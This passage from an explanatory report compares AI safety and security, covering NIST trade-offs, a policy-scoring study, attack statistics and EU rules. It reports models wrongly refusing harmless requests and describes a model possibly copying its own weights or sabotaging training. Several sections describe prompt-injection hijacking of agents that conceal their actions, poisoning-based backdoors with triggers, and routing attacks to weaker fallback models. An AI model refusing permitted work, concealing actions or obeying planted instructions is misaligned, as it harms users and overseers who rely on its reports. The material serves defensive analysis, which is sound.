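None of these examples describes a conflict between safety and security. Vassilev, the NIST researcher who is first author of the catalogue of attacks, comes closer in a presentation, saying that it is "impossible to simultaneously maximize" performance on all the attributes and that resistance to attack can conflict with accuracy and with explainability. For the network operator, the conflict with explainability might concern how much the assistant reveals about its reasons. Detailed explanations help staff catch bad advice, but they may also help a dishonest insider learn which records influence the assistant. Vassilev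 says organisations have to accept such trade-offs and set priorities according to the system and its use.

NIST leaves organisations to set those priorities. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and organisations should make it in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable". People also have to judge how to measure each property and what level is good enough. A general guide has limits, and this approach lets organisations account for their own circumstances. However, two companies could follow the framework carefully, make opposite choices about security, and both be able to defend them.

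NIST calls for "balancing" the characteristics, which suggests that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. But it also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests the opposite. Suppose the assistant scores 0.9 for reliability, 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for security, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the characteristics count equally, balancing them gives the average, 0.7, while a weakest-link rule gives the lowest score, 0.3. The operator might install the assistant under the first rule and reject it under the second.

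NIST prescribes neither formula. An organisation could combine the two by setting a minimum for each property and allowing trade-offs only above it. Voluntary frameworks leave the organisation to choose the minimum for security, unless a law or a security standard sets it.

### Scoring policy texts

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, the Harvard-based team of Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly AI policies emphasise five aims: "Safety & Security", "National Security", antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. For each aim they wrote a rubric, a list of topics with weights that add up to 100%. The five rubrics have 31 items in total. The team recruited 24 specialists, most of them based in the United States, through personal networks and referrals, and interviewed them about the design.

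They then scored 91 documents, nearly all American. Their software cut each one into overlapping passages of 200 words and used a language model to turn every passage and every rubric item into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each item *rᵢ*, the software kept only the passage *p* that matched it best, and it combined the results using the weights *wᵢ*:

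score = Σ *wᵢ* × maxₚ similarity(*p*, *rᵢ*)

The scores run from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for six documents on two of the rubrics.

| Document | Safety & Security | National Security |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 58.08 | 51.58 |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026, AI provisions | 52.69 | 60.21 |
| NIST's AI framework | 59.70 | 53.20 |
| ISO's standard for AI management systems | 61.75 | 52.72 |
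| US AI Action Plan, section on secure-by-design AI | 55.84 | 61.50 |
| Sherman Act, a US competition law of 1890 | 36.51 | 40.71 |

The study's main text gives figures of 61.41 and 52.89 for the EU AI Act, which differ from those in the table. The table's figure for "Safety & Security", 58.08, is more likely to be right, because the published weights and item scores produce exactly that number. On either set of figures, the EU law leans towards safety and security, and the American defence law leans towards national security.

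Carvão and colleagues consider the overlap between aims their main finding. Some of the specialists they interviewed wanted less of it, while others thought it informative. The researchers agree with the second group and attribute the overlap to "genuine policy interdependencies", since a cyberattack on an AI system can be both an operational problem and a matter of national defence. Of the 20 documents they had filed under "Safety & Security", only nine scored highest on that rubric. Eight scored highest on "National Security", including all seven sections of the US AI Action Plan in the group, and the other three scored highest on civil and human rights.

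Some of this overlap comes from the rubrics. Cybersecurity makes up 15% of the "Safety & Security" rubric. The "National Security" rubric gives 15% to cyber defence and 20% to protecting critical infrastructure. The researchers acknowledge that both of these items overlap with the cybersecurity item. A document that discusses cybersecurity at length will therefore tend to score well on both rubrics, so the scores cannot show how much safety and national security overlap in policy rather than just in the researchers' categories.

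A partial test would be to recalculate the scores without the shared items. Removing the cybersecurity item lowers the EU AI Act's "Safety & Security" score only slightly, from 58.08 to 57.52. But the overlap also depends on the Act's "National Security" score without the shared items, which can't be calculated from the study's tables because they break down each document's score only for the rubric under which the team filed it. Other researchers could finish the test using the study's public code.

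The team also ran its method on 883 more documents from a Georgetown University database and found similar patterns. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on which documents the team originally selected, but the problem of shared content remains because the rubrics were the same. When the team had two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, classify the same documents, their results differed from the team's mainly over whether a text belonged under "Safety & Security" or "National Security".

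Similarity scores also don't measure legal force. Carvão and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish between provisions that promote, restrict or exempt something. A bill to protect whistleblowers scored 61.31 on the cybersecurity item, slightly above the EU AI Act's 61.26, although a right to report a problem is very different from a duty to prevent one. A middling score also doesn't indicate moderate attention to AI. The Sherman Act, written decades before the first electronic computer, scored 36.51 on "Safety & Security", so a large part of the scale reflects what legal texts have in common.

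Small differences in the scores may be especially unreliable because the published tables contain errors. Three documents in the "National Security" group have identical scores on all six items but totals of 43.61, 47.05 and 52.64, which is impossible with fixed weights. The broad contrast between the two laws has more support in the case of the defence act, which six commercial language models also rated higher on national security than on safety and security. However, the models disagreed widely about how much higher, and their "Safety & Security" scores for the same text ranged from 19 to 55.

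Two policies require the same kind of security only if their provisions agree on who must protect what, against whom, and with what proof. The OECD's Principle 1.4 and the G7 code both cover security and misuse, but they differ considerably on these points. The principle describes how systems should behave, while the code gives developers specific precautions to take.

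## How attacks cause safety failures and safety flaws invite attacks

A short calculation shows that tests on ordinary inputs provide little evidence about attacks. A company that has to demonstrate both safety and security therefore can't rely on those tests for both.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let *f*(*x*) be the advice that the network operator's assistant gives on input *x*, and let *D* describe how often each kind of input turns up in ordinary work. Reliability is then a probability:

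reliability = P(*f*(*x*) is correct), for *x* picked at random from *D*

An attacker deliberately chooses from the set *A* of inputs they can submit, such as an outside contractor's repair requests, and needs only one that makes the assistant fail. Qi and colleagues contrast this worst case with the average.

Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary uses. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 uses is

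1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. A team that tests the assistant on 1,000 typical requests will therefore probably miss the fault, and would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker who knows what triggers the fault can produce it every time.

Attackers who don't know the trigger can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

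1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634

or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. A developer can truthfully report that 99% of attacks fail and still have a system that a patient attacker will probably break into within a day.

### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. Suppose instead that the 1% is an average over a hundred network operators. One has a badly configured assistant, and the attack always works there. It never works at the other ninety-nine. An attacker who picks one operator at random and attacks it 100 times then has a 1% chance of success rather than 63%.

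More generally, if the success rate *p* varies between targets, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts on a random target is

1 − E[(1 − *p*)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[*p*])ⁿ

The right-hand side is what someone gets by putting the average rate into the simple formula, and it is too high whenever targets differ.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, the American AI institute, describes how CAISI's staff tried to make an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts at each attack raised the average to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures would be less than one in a billion, so the average should have been almost 100%. The tasks probably differed in difficulty. For example, the average would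 also be 80% if four tasks always succeeded eventually and one never did.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. The first attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Repeated attempts therefore helped the attacker, but much more slowly than the simple formula predicts, since independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by the eighth.

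The formula can also give too low a figure, because attackers learn from their failures. The strongest attack in the public test suite CAISI used succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers (specialists who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for that model. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had set aside for testing. The model had not changed, so the 11% mostly reflected how old the attacks were.

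### From an attack to a dangerous recommendation

An attack on the network operator's assistant could begin with a contractor's repair request that contains hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and reports that a parallel line is in service when it is not. If a planner relies on this report, a hospital may lose its supply. The prompt injection has already breached the assistant's security by the time the assistant gives the false report, but the planner can still prevent the safety failure by noticing that something is wrong.

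In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether users could notice an attack. In their public competition, an attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Many agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for users to inspect effectively.

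Human approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks if the planner sees only the assistant's summary. A planner who also looks up the parallel line in the outage database can check the summary against data the attacker may not have altered.

A data poisoning attack may happen months before it causes harm. Someone who can add records to the assistant's training data might give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose the assistant approves any repair request that mentions a certain contractor. Its owner could test it on thousands of requests that mention other contractors and find nothing wrong.

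Inspecting the training data may not reveal the problem either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once developers add clean examples of a similar kind. The contrast with the clean examples seems to help the model connect the behaviour with the trigger. In a harmless demonstration, a model trained only on the poisoned data never answered in German. After the researchers mixed in clean data, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under one particular prompt but did not change the rate under a normal prompt.

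A network operator that buys training data from two suppliers could therefore test each dataset separately, find both acceptable, and still create a backdoor by combining them. But Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. Their experiments show that the effect exists but do not measure how often an attacker could rely on it. The results are a good reason to test the finished model as well as its data, although testers can miss a trigger they do not think to try.

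### From a safety flaw to an opening for attackers

Sometimes a safety flaw comes first and invites an attack. Suppose the assistant treats a missing temperature reading as a normal one. Sensors seldom fail, so the developers log this as a minor reliability fault that affects 1 in 10,000 requests, and they put off repairing it. But someone who can disconnect a sensor can cause the fault at will, including on the hottest evening of the year. Developers who rank faults by how often they occur in ordinary use will underrate this one unless they also ask whether someone could cause it on purpose.

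Over-compliance works in a similar way. An assistant that follows any instruction is unsafe even among honest people, since it will skip a check when a tired planner tells it to. It will also follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an experiment in which an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board. The board contained instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed them in 52% of runs. Both models almost always found the board, but GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in only 27% of runs, against 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

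Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model of which Fable has more safeguards, reports a subtler form of over-compliance. Reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to harmful requests framed as legitimate, for example as an academic exercise. It sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. A dishonest user can look for this weakness, which a confused but honest user might also trigger by accident. The reviewers did not find the pattern pervasive, and the standard instructions on Anthropic's website partly corrected it.

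A safeguard can create an opening for attackers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Fable's safeguards pass some tasks to a fallback model, and that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the system ran on that fallback. If a network operator's assistant switches models when a request looks dangerous, the operator needs to test the fallback as thoroughly as the original, because otherwise making a request look dangerous may be an attacker's easiest way to reach a weaker model.

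### Attack measurements from 2025 and 2026

Two large public competitions provide much of the evidence on how often prompt injection works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. The organisers defined prompt injection more broadly than most policy documents do, counting both hostile instructions that a user types (direct) and those that an attacker plants in outside material (indirect). Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. The indirect rate matters more for the network operator, whose assistant reads other people's documents overnight.

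Dziemian and colleagues ran the later competition with AI companies and the British and American AI institutes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Much of the apparent improvement in these results over the earlier competition's overall rate of 12.7% comes from how the organisers counted. The earlier rate divides successes by user sessions. Dividing its more than 62,000 successes by about 1.8 million attempts gives roughly 3.4%, close to the later competition's overall rate of 3.2% per attempt. The similar rates do not show that agents made no progress, because the models and scenarios differed and the later competition was harder for attackers, who usually had to hide what they had done.

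The later results also show how far the average success rate can be from the worst case. Only about 1 in 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models, so an attacker who already has a working attack has roughly even odds rather than 1 in 200. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

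Attackers in the competition could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange. They did not study attackers who adapt over several exchanges. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the study, and their companies' models were among those tested. However, participants did not know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism in the results less likely.

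Buyers cannot assume that the most capable model is also the most secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, across 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was weak (*r* = −0.31) and not statistically significant. It recommends comparing models' security directly.

Developers publish their own figures too. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives later results for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra come from attacks that Gray Swan, which hosted the later competition, selected from its 2026 contests.

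| Source | What attackers faced | Size of test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Agents built on 22 models | About 1.8 million attempts | 12.7% of sessions |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Agents built on 13 models | 271,588 attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | About 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per result | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with the newest ones |
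| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 in a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan test | 1,810 selected attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The table does not rank the models. Even the two Gray Swan results are comparable only if both companies used the same attacks and similar safeguards. A model's results depend heavily on the task. Attackers often defeated Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen, but VentureBeat reports that it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. According to another VentureBeat article, which compares developers' disclosures in spring 2026, Anthropic published results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published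 no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since reported repeated attempts for Astra.

The trend within each company is nonetheless encouraging. Opus 5's result in the browser is the best in the table, though zero successes in 129 scenarios does not prove that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that the agent will face, the 95% upper limit would be about 2.3%, since 0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05. Attackers do not choose their attacks at random, so the true rate could be higher. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, warned that even after 6,000 attempts had failed in one test, somebody with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but advises against using agents wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

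### What protection costs

Vassilev's warning that resistance to attack can conflict with accuracy reflects years of research on image classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the conflict can be built into the problem, because some clues are useful in ordinary conditions but easy for an attacker to change. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, could also widen the gaps in accuracy between classes of images, as Xu and colleagues found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021). Those classes were kinds of object, but the same mechanism could also widen gaps between groups of people.

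The network operator might face a version of this problem. Suppose its assistant is right 98% of the time when it uses engineers' free-text notes and 95% of the time when it ignores them, and that an attacker who can write a note can always mislead it. If attackers tamper with a share *q* of the requests, an assistant that uses the notes is right 0.98 × (1 − *q*) of the time. Using the notes is therefore more accurate than ignoring them as long as *q* is below about 3%.

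If accuracy were the only concern, an operator that expects few attacks should keep using the notes. But attackers would pick the requests where a mistake does the most damage, so the operator should compare expected harm as well as error rates. Ignoring the notes could also be unfair. If rural substations have poor formal records and depend on the notes, most of the loss in accuracy will affect their customers.

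Newer results for language models suggest that adversarial training need not make a model much less useful. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker while trying to preserve its ability to complete legitimate tasks. In the company's internal test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. In separate tests, OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI changed many things between the models, so these results do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, but they do show that developers can improve resistance and helpfulness together. Even at a failure rate of 0.21%, a thousand independent attacks would have about an 88% chance of at least one success.

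More adversarial training does not always make AI agents more secure. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes, so developers who judge their training data by its size can overestimate how much of the range of possible attacks it covers.

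A model that refuses more requests will usually stop more harmful ones, but it will also turn away more people with legitimate needs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, when its coding agent received cyber-related requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more harmless ones.

The tests of Fable 5.1 allow a closer comparison, because Anthropic tested the same model with and without the standard instructions from its website. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of appropriate responses was 60% without the instructions and 94% with them. Wrongful refusals of harmless questions rose from zero to 0.45% on this subject and from zero to 0.34% across all the subjects tested. The gain in appropriate responses was large and the increase in wrongful refusals small, although the 60% and 94% figures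 have wide margins of error, 14 and 7 percentage points respectively.

Filters outside the model can reduce performance more. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so differences between their scores reflect the safeguards around them. paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Losses like this can become a safety problem for a network operator, for example when an assistant refuses to discuss a dangerous fault with staff because their description resembles sabotage.

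Changing a system's design to make it more secure can also make it less useful. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* describes a safeguard for groups of agents that pass work to one another. In one benchmark, its developers recorded no successful attacks. In another, the agents' average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent was safeguarded separately. Because the gain and the loss come from different tests, they do not show how much usefulness is lost for a given gain in security. A network operator might still accept a loss of that size for an assistant that can switch lines, but not for one that only drafts reports.

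### Measures that improve both

Some precautions reduce the harm from both mistakes and attacks because they work whatever caused the bad action. The clearest example is limiting what an agent can do. If the assistant can recommend a switching operation but cannot carry it out, neither a hallucination nor a hidden instruction can cut off a hospital without a human decision. Restricting the documents it can read also reduces accidental leaks and leaves attackers fewer places to hide instructions.

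Another example is a rule that an agent must ask before it does something consequential. OpenAI tested such a rule in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions designed to produce mistakes. Under the rule, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks that ended in misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions or leaked data, fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%.

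A confirmation rule should also stop some attacks, since a hijacked agent would have to ask before sending money or files to a stranger. How many it stops depends on the person who answers, and even a careful planner may stop reading the requests if forty arrive in a night. An agent that conceals an attack in its final report could also describe a harmful action as routine when it asks for permission, so the approval screen should show the action itself, not just the agent's description.

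## Laws and standards that require both safety and security

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these precautions legal duties. It sets separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, used in sensitive areas such as medical devices, hiring and critical infrastructure, and for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both sets of rules include safety and security requirements, but they divide safety from security differently.

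### Article 15 and high-risk systems

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, attaches different duties to each property:

- **Accuracy.** The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use.
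- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup plans. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become new inputs.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider has to address data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

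Robustness here covers faults but not attacks, so a broken sensor and a forged reading fall under different paragraphs. The provider has to deal with both, so the tests should cover both.

The Act is much less clear about how much resistance counts as "appropriate". Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the relevant paragraph does not mention cybersecurity. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, but the provider could have tested with old attacks, which can make a system look far more secure than it is, as CAISI's tests showed. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, which they say earlier research had largely neglected.

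Most of the Act's other safety requirements for high-risk systems are in neighbouring articles. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and Article 14 requires human oversight.

### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

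Unlike Article 15, Article 55 does not mention accuracy or robustness. A developer could therefore comply even if its model often gave poor advice about power lines, as long as the errors posed no systemic risk. The company that builds a high-risk product on the model has to deal with those errors.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out detailed commitments for meeting the four duties. It is voluntary, but the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that developers can use it to demonstrate compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

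### Why one document covers both

In the chapter itself, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, require each signatory to write a single Safety and Security Framework. The framework describes how the developer will carry out a repeating process:

1. The developer identifies systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
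2. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model.
3. It compares the risks with acceptance criteria, allowing a safety margin in case the tests missed something or somebody gets past the safeguards.
4. If the risks are unacceptable, it adds safety measures, security measures or both, and repeats the assessment before proceeding.

Safety measures here are mostly changes to the model's behaviour or limits on who can use it. Security measures prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Both belong in one document because they affect the same decision in step 3.

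A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose misuse through the developer's own service has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. Thieves have a 5% chance of copying the model's weights and, if they succeed, a 20% chance of causing the same disaster. The total risk is roughly

0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.02

or 2%. Perfect filters would only halve it, because thieves can run their copy without the filters. Perfect protection against theft would also only halve it. A safety team that looked only at the filters and a security team that looked only at the weights would each report a risk of 1%, which might be acceptable when 2% is not.

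Samwald and colleagues require the safety measures themselves to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes attempts to jailbreak the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Qi and colleagues likewise argue that a safeguard is an asset worth protecting.

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has drafted a template for such frameworks. METR interprets the Code as requiring a framework to explain how the developer will identify, analyse and accept risks, and to describe both safety and security protections. The framework also has to name who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Since none of these roles belongs specifically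 to safety or security staff, the person who owns a risk should have to consider how both safety failures and security failures could lead to the same disaster.

The Code only partly addresses Singhal's objection that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Signatories still write their own criteria, but they have to justify them and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. The office can therefore challenge criteria that would otherwise remain internal.

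Safety and security can also conflict within the framework. Outside evaluators may need access to a model's internal calculations, or to a version with few safeguards, to find dangerous behaviour, but each additional person with such access increases the risk of a leak. Samwald and colleagues tell developers to give evaluators adequate access and to protect the model during tests, and they require evaluators to have their own information security procedures. They do not say how much access a developer may refuse on security grounds.

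### Protecting the weights

A signatory first has to specify which attackers its security measures should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. For weights it has not published, the developer then has to:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores a copy;
- control access to those devices and raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device it does not manage;
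- encrypt stored and transmitted weights, with at least 256-bit security;
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory;
- restrict physical access to data centres;
- limit which people and programs can reach the weights, and check their permissions at least every six months.

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must test its defences and obtain independent reviews where its own expertise is inadequate.

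The most unusual requirement concerns insiders. Background checks and staff training are standard, but Samwald and colleagues also count the model as a possible insider, because it might copy its own weights to another computer or sabotage training. They require developers to run models in isolated environments to reduce this risk. The Code defines the threat by actions such as copying weights, whether or not a model can intend them, so it avoids the problem that misaligned agents pose for Lin and colleagues' intent test.

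The Code does not expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, although a developer that expects them to attack must guard against them. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is already free to download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because thieves gain little from stealing a model worse than one they can download for free. It makes less sense for tampering, because a network operator that relies on an exempt model still needs to know that nobody has altered it. Article 55 contains no such exemption, and Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

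### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before many of those requirements would have applied. The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out.

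| Requirements | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 55, for new models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55, for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 15, for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

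High-risk systems on the market before their compliance date do not have to meet Article 15 unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from redesigning old products, but it could also discourage major security improvements, because a significant redesign would make the product subject to all the requirements.

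### The Cyber Resilience Act

Many AI systems also fall under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning most connected hardware and software. A company that met both laws separately might have to prove the same things twice. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act therefore lets compliance with that law count towards Article 15 of the AI Act, on three conditions:

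1. The product meets the security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the requirements too.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, the document in which the manufacturer states that its product complies, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Under the third condition, ordinary software security does not automatically count as AI security. A declaration that covers passwords and updates but not poisoned training data would not show compliance with all of Article 15. Under the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the manufacturer's risk assessment should therefore consider attempts to alter how an AI system is used.

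Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the article's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply. Meeting Article 15 does not count as compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. Products normally go through the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws, but some important and critical products must still go through the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedure.

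The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find, without changing how the laws interact. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027. That is nine days after Article 15 takes effect for critical infrastructure, so a company that releases a product between those dates may have to prove the product's cybersecurity directly under Article 15.

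### Dedicated security standards

Engineers have to work out what phrases such as "appropriate level" require, and technical standards are supposed to help. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A standard is harmonised if the Commission requested it to support the law and the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. Following the Code of Practice gives no such presumption.

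At the start of 2026, only one of five major documents on AI security was finished. This was *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, from ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology. It is based on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which argued that AI needs its own security rules because of threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Within three months, ETSI (2025) had turned the British code into a technical specification with 13 principles across five stages of a system's life. By December, the specification had become a European standard.

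| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI systems, from design to end of life | Wider safety questions and the use of AI to attack others | Published in December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats to AI systems and how to respond | Requirements that an auditor could certify, and general AI safety | Draft international standard in 2025 |
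| CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282 | The cybersecurity part of Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness, which have a separate draft | In preparation, with publication planned for late 2026 |
| NIST control overlays | Selected security controls for five kinds of AI use, including single agents and groups of agents | Whether an AI system's answers are correct, safe or fair | Concept paper in August 2025, with first draft material in early 2026 |
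| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Securing AI, using AI for cyber defence, and countering AI-assisted attacks | Accidents and harms unrelated to cybersecurity | Preliminary draft in December 2025 |

The two NIST documents are voluntary and adapt security guidance that many organisations already use. An overlay identifies which controls in NIST's existing catalogue matter for a particular kind of AI system. The Cyber AI Profile is broader because it covers attacks carried out with AI as well as attacks on AI.

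CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing prEN 18282 specifically for the AI Act, so companies that follow it could eventually be presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. ETSI's standard covers a similar subject but has a different legal effect. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry for ETSI's standard from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. A company can use the standard as good evidence of security practice, but following it does not necessarily satisfy Article 15.

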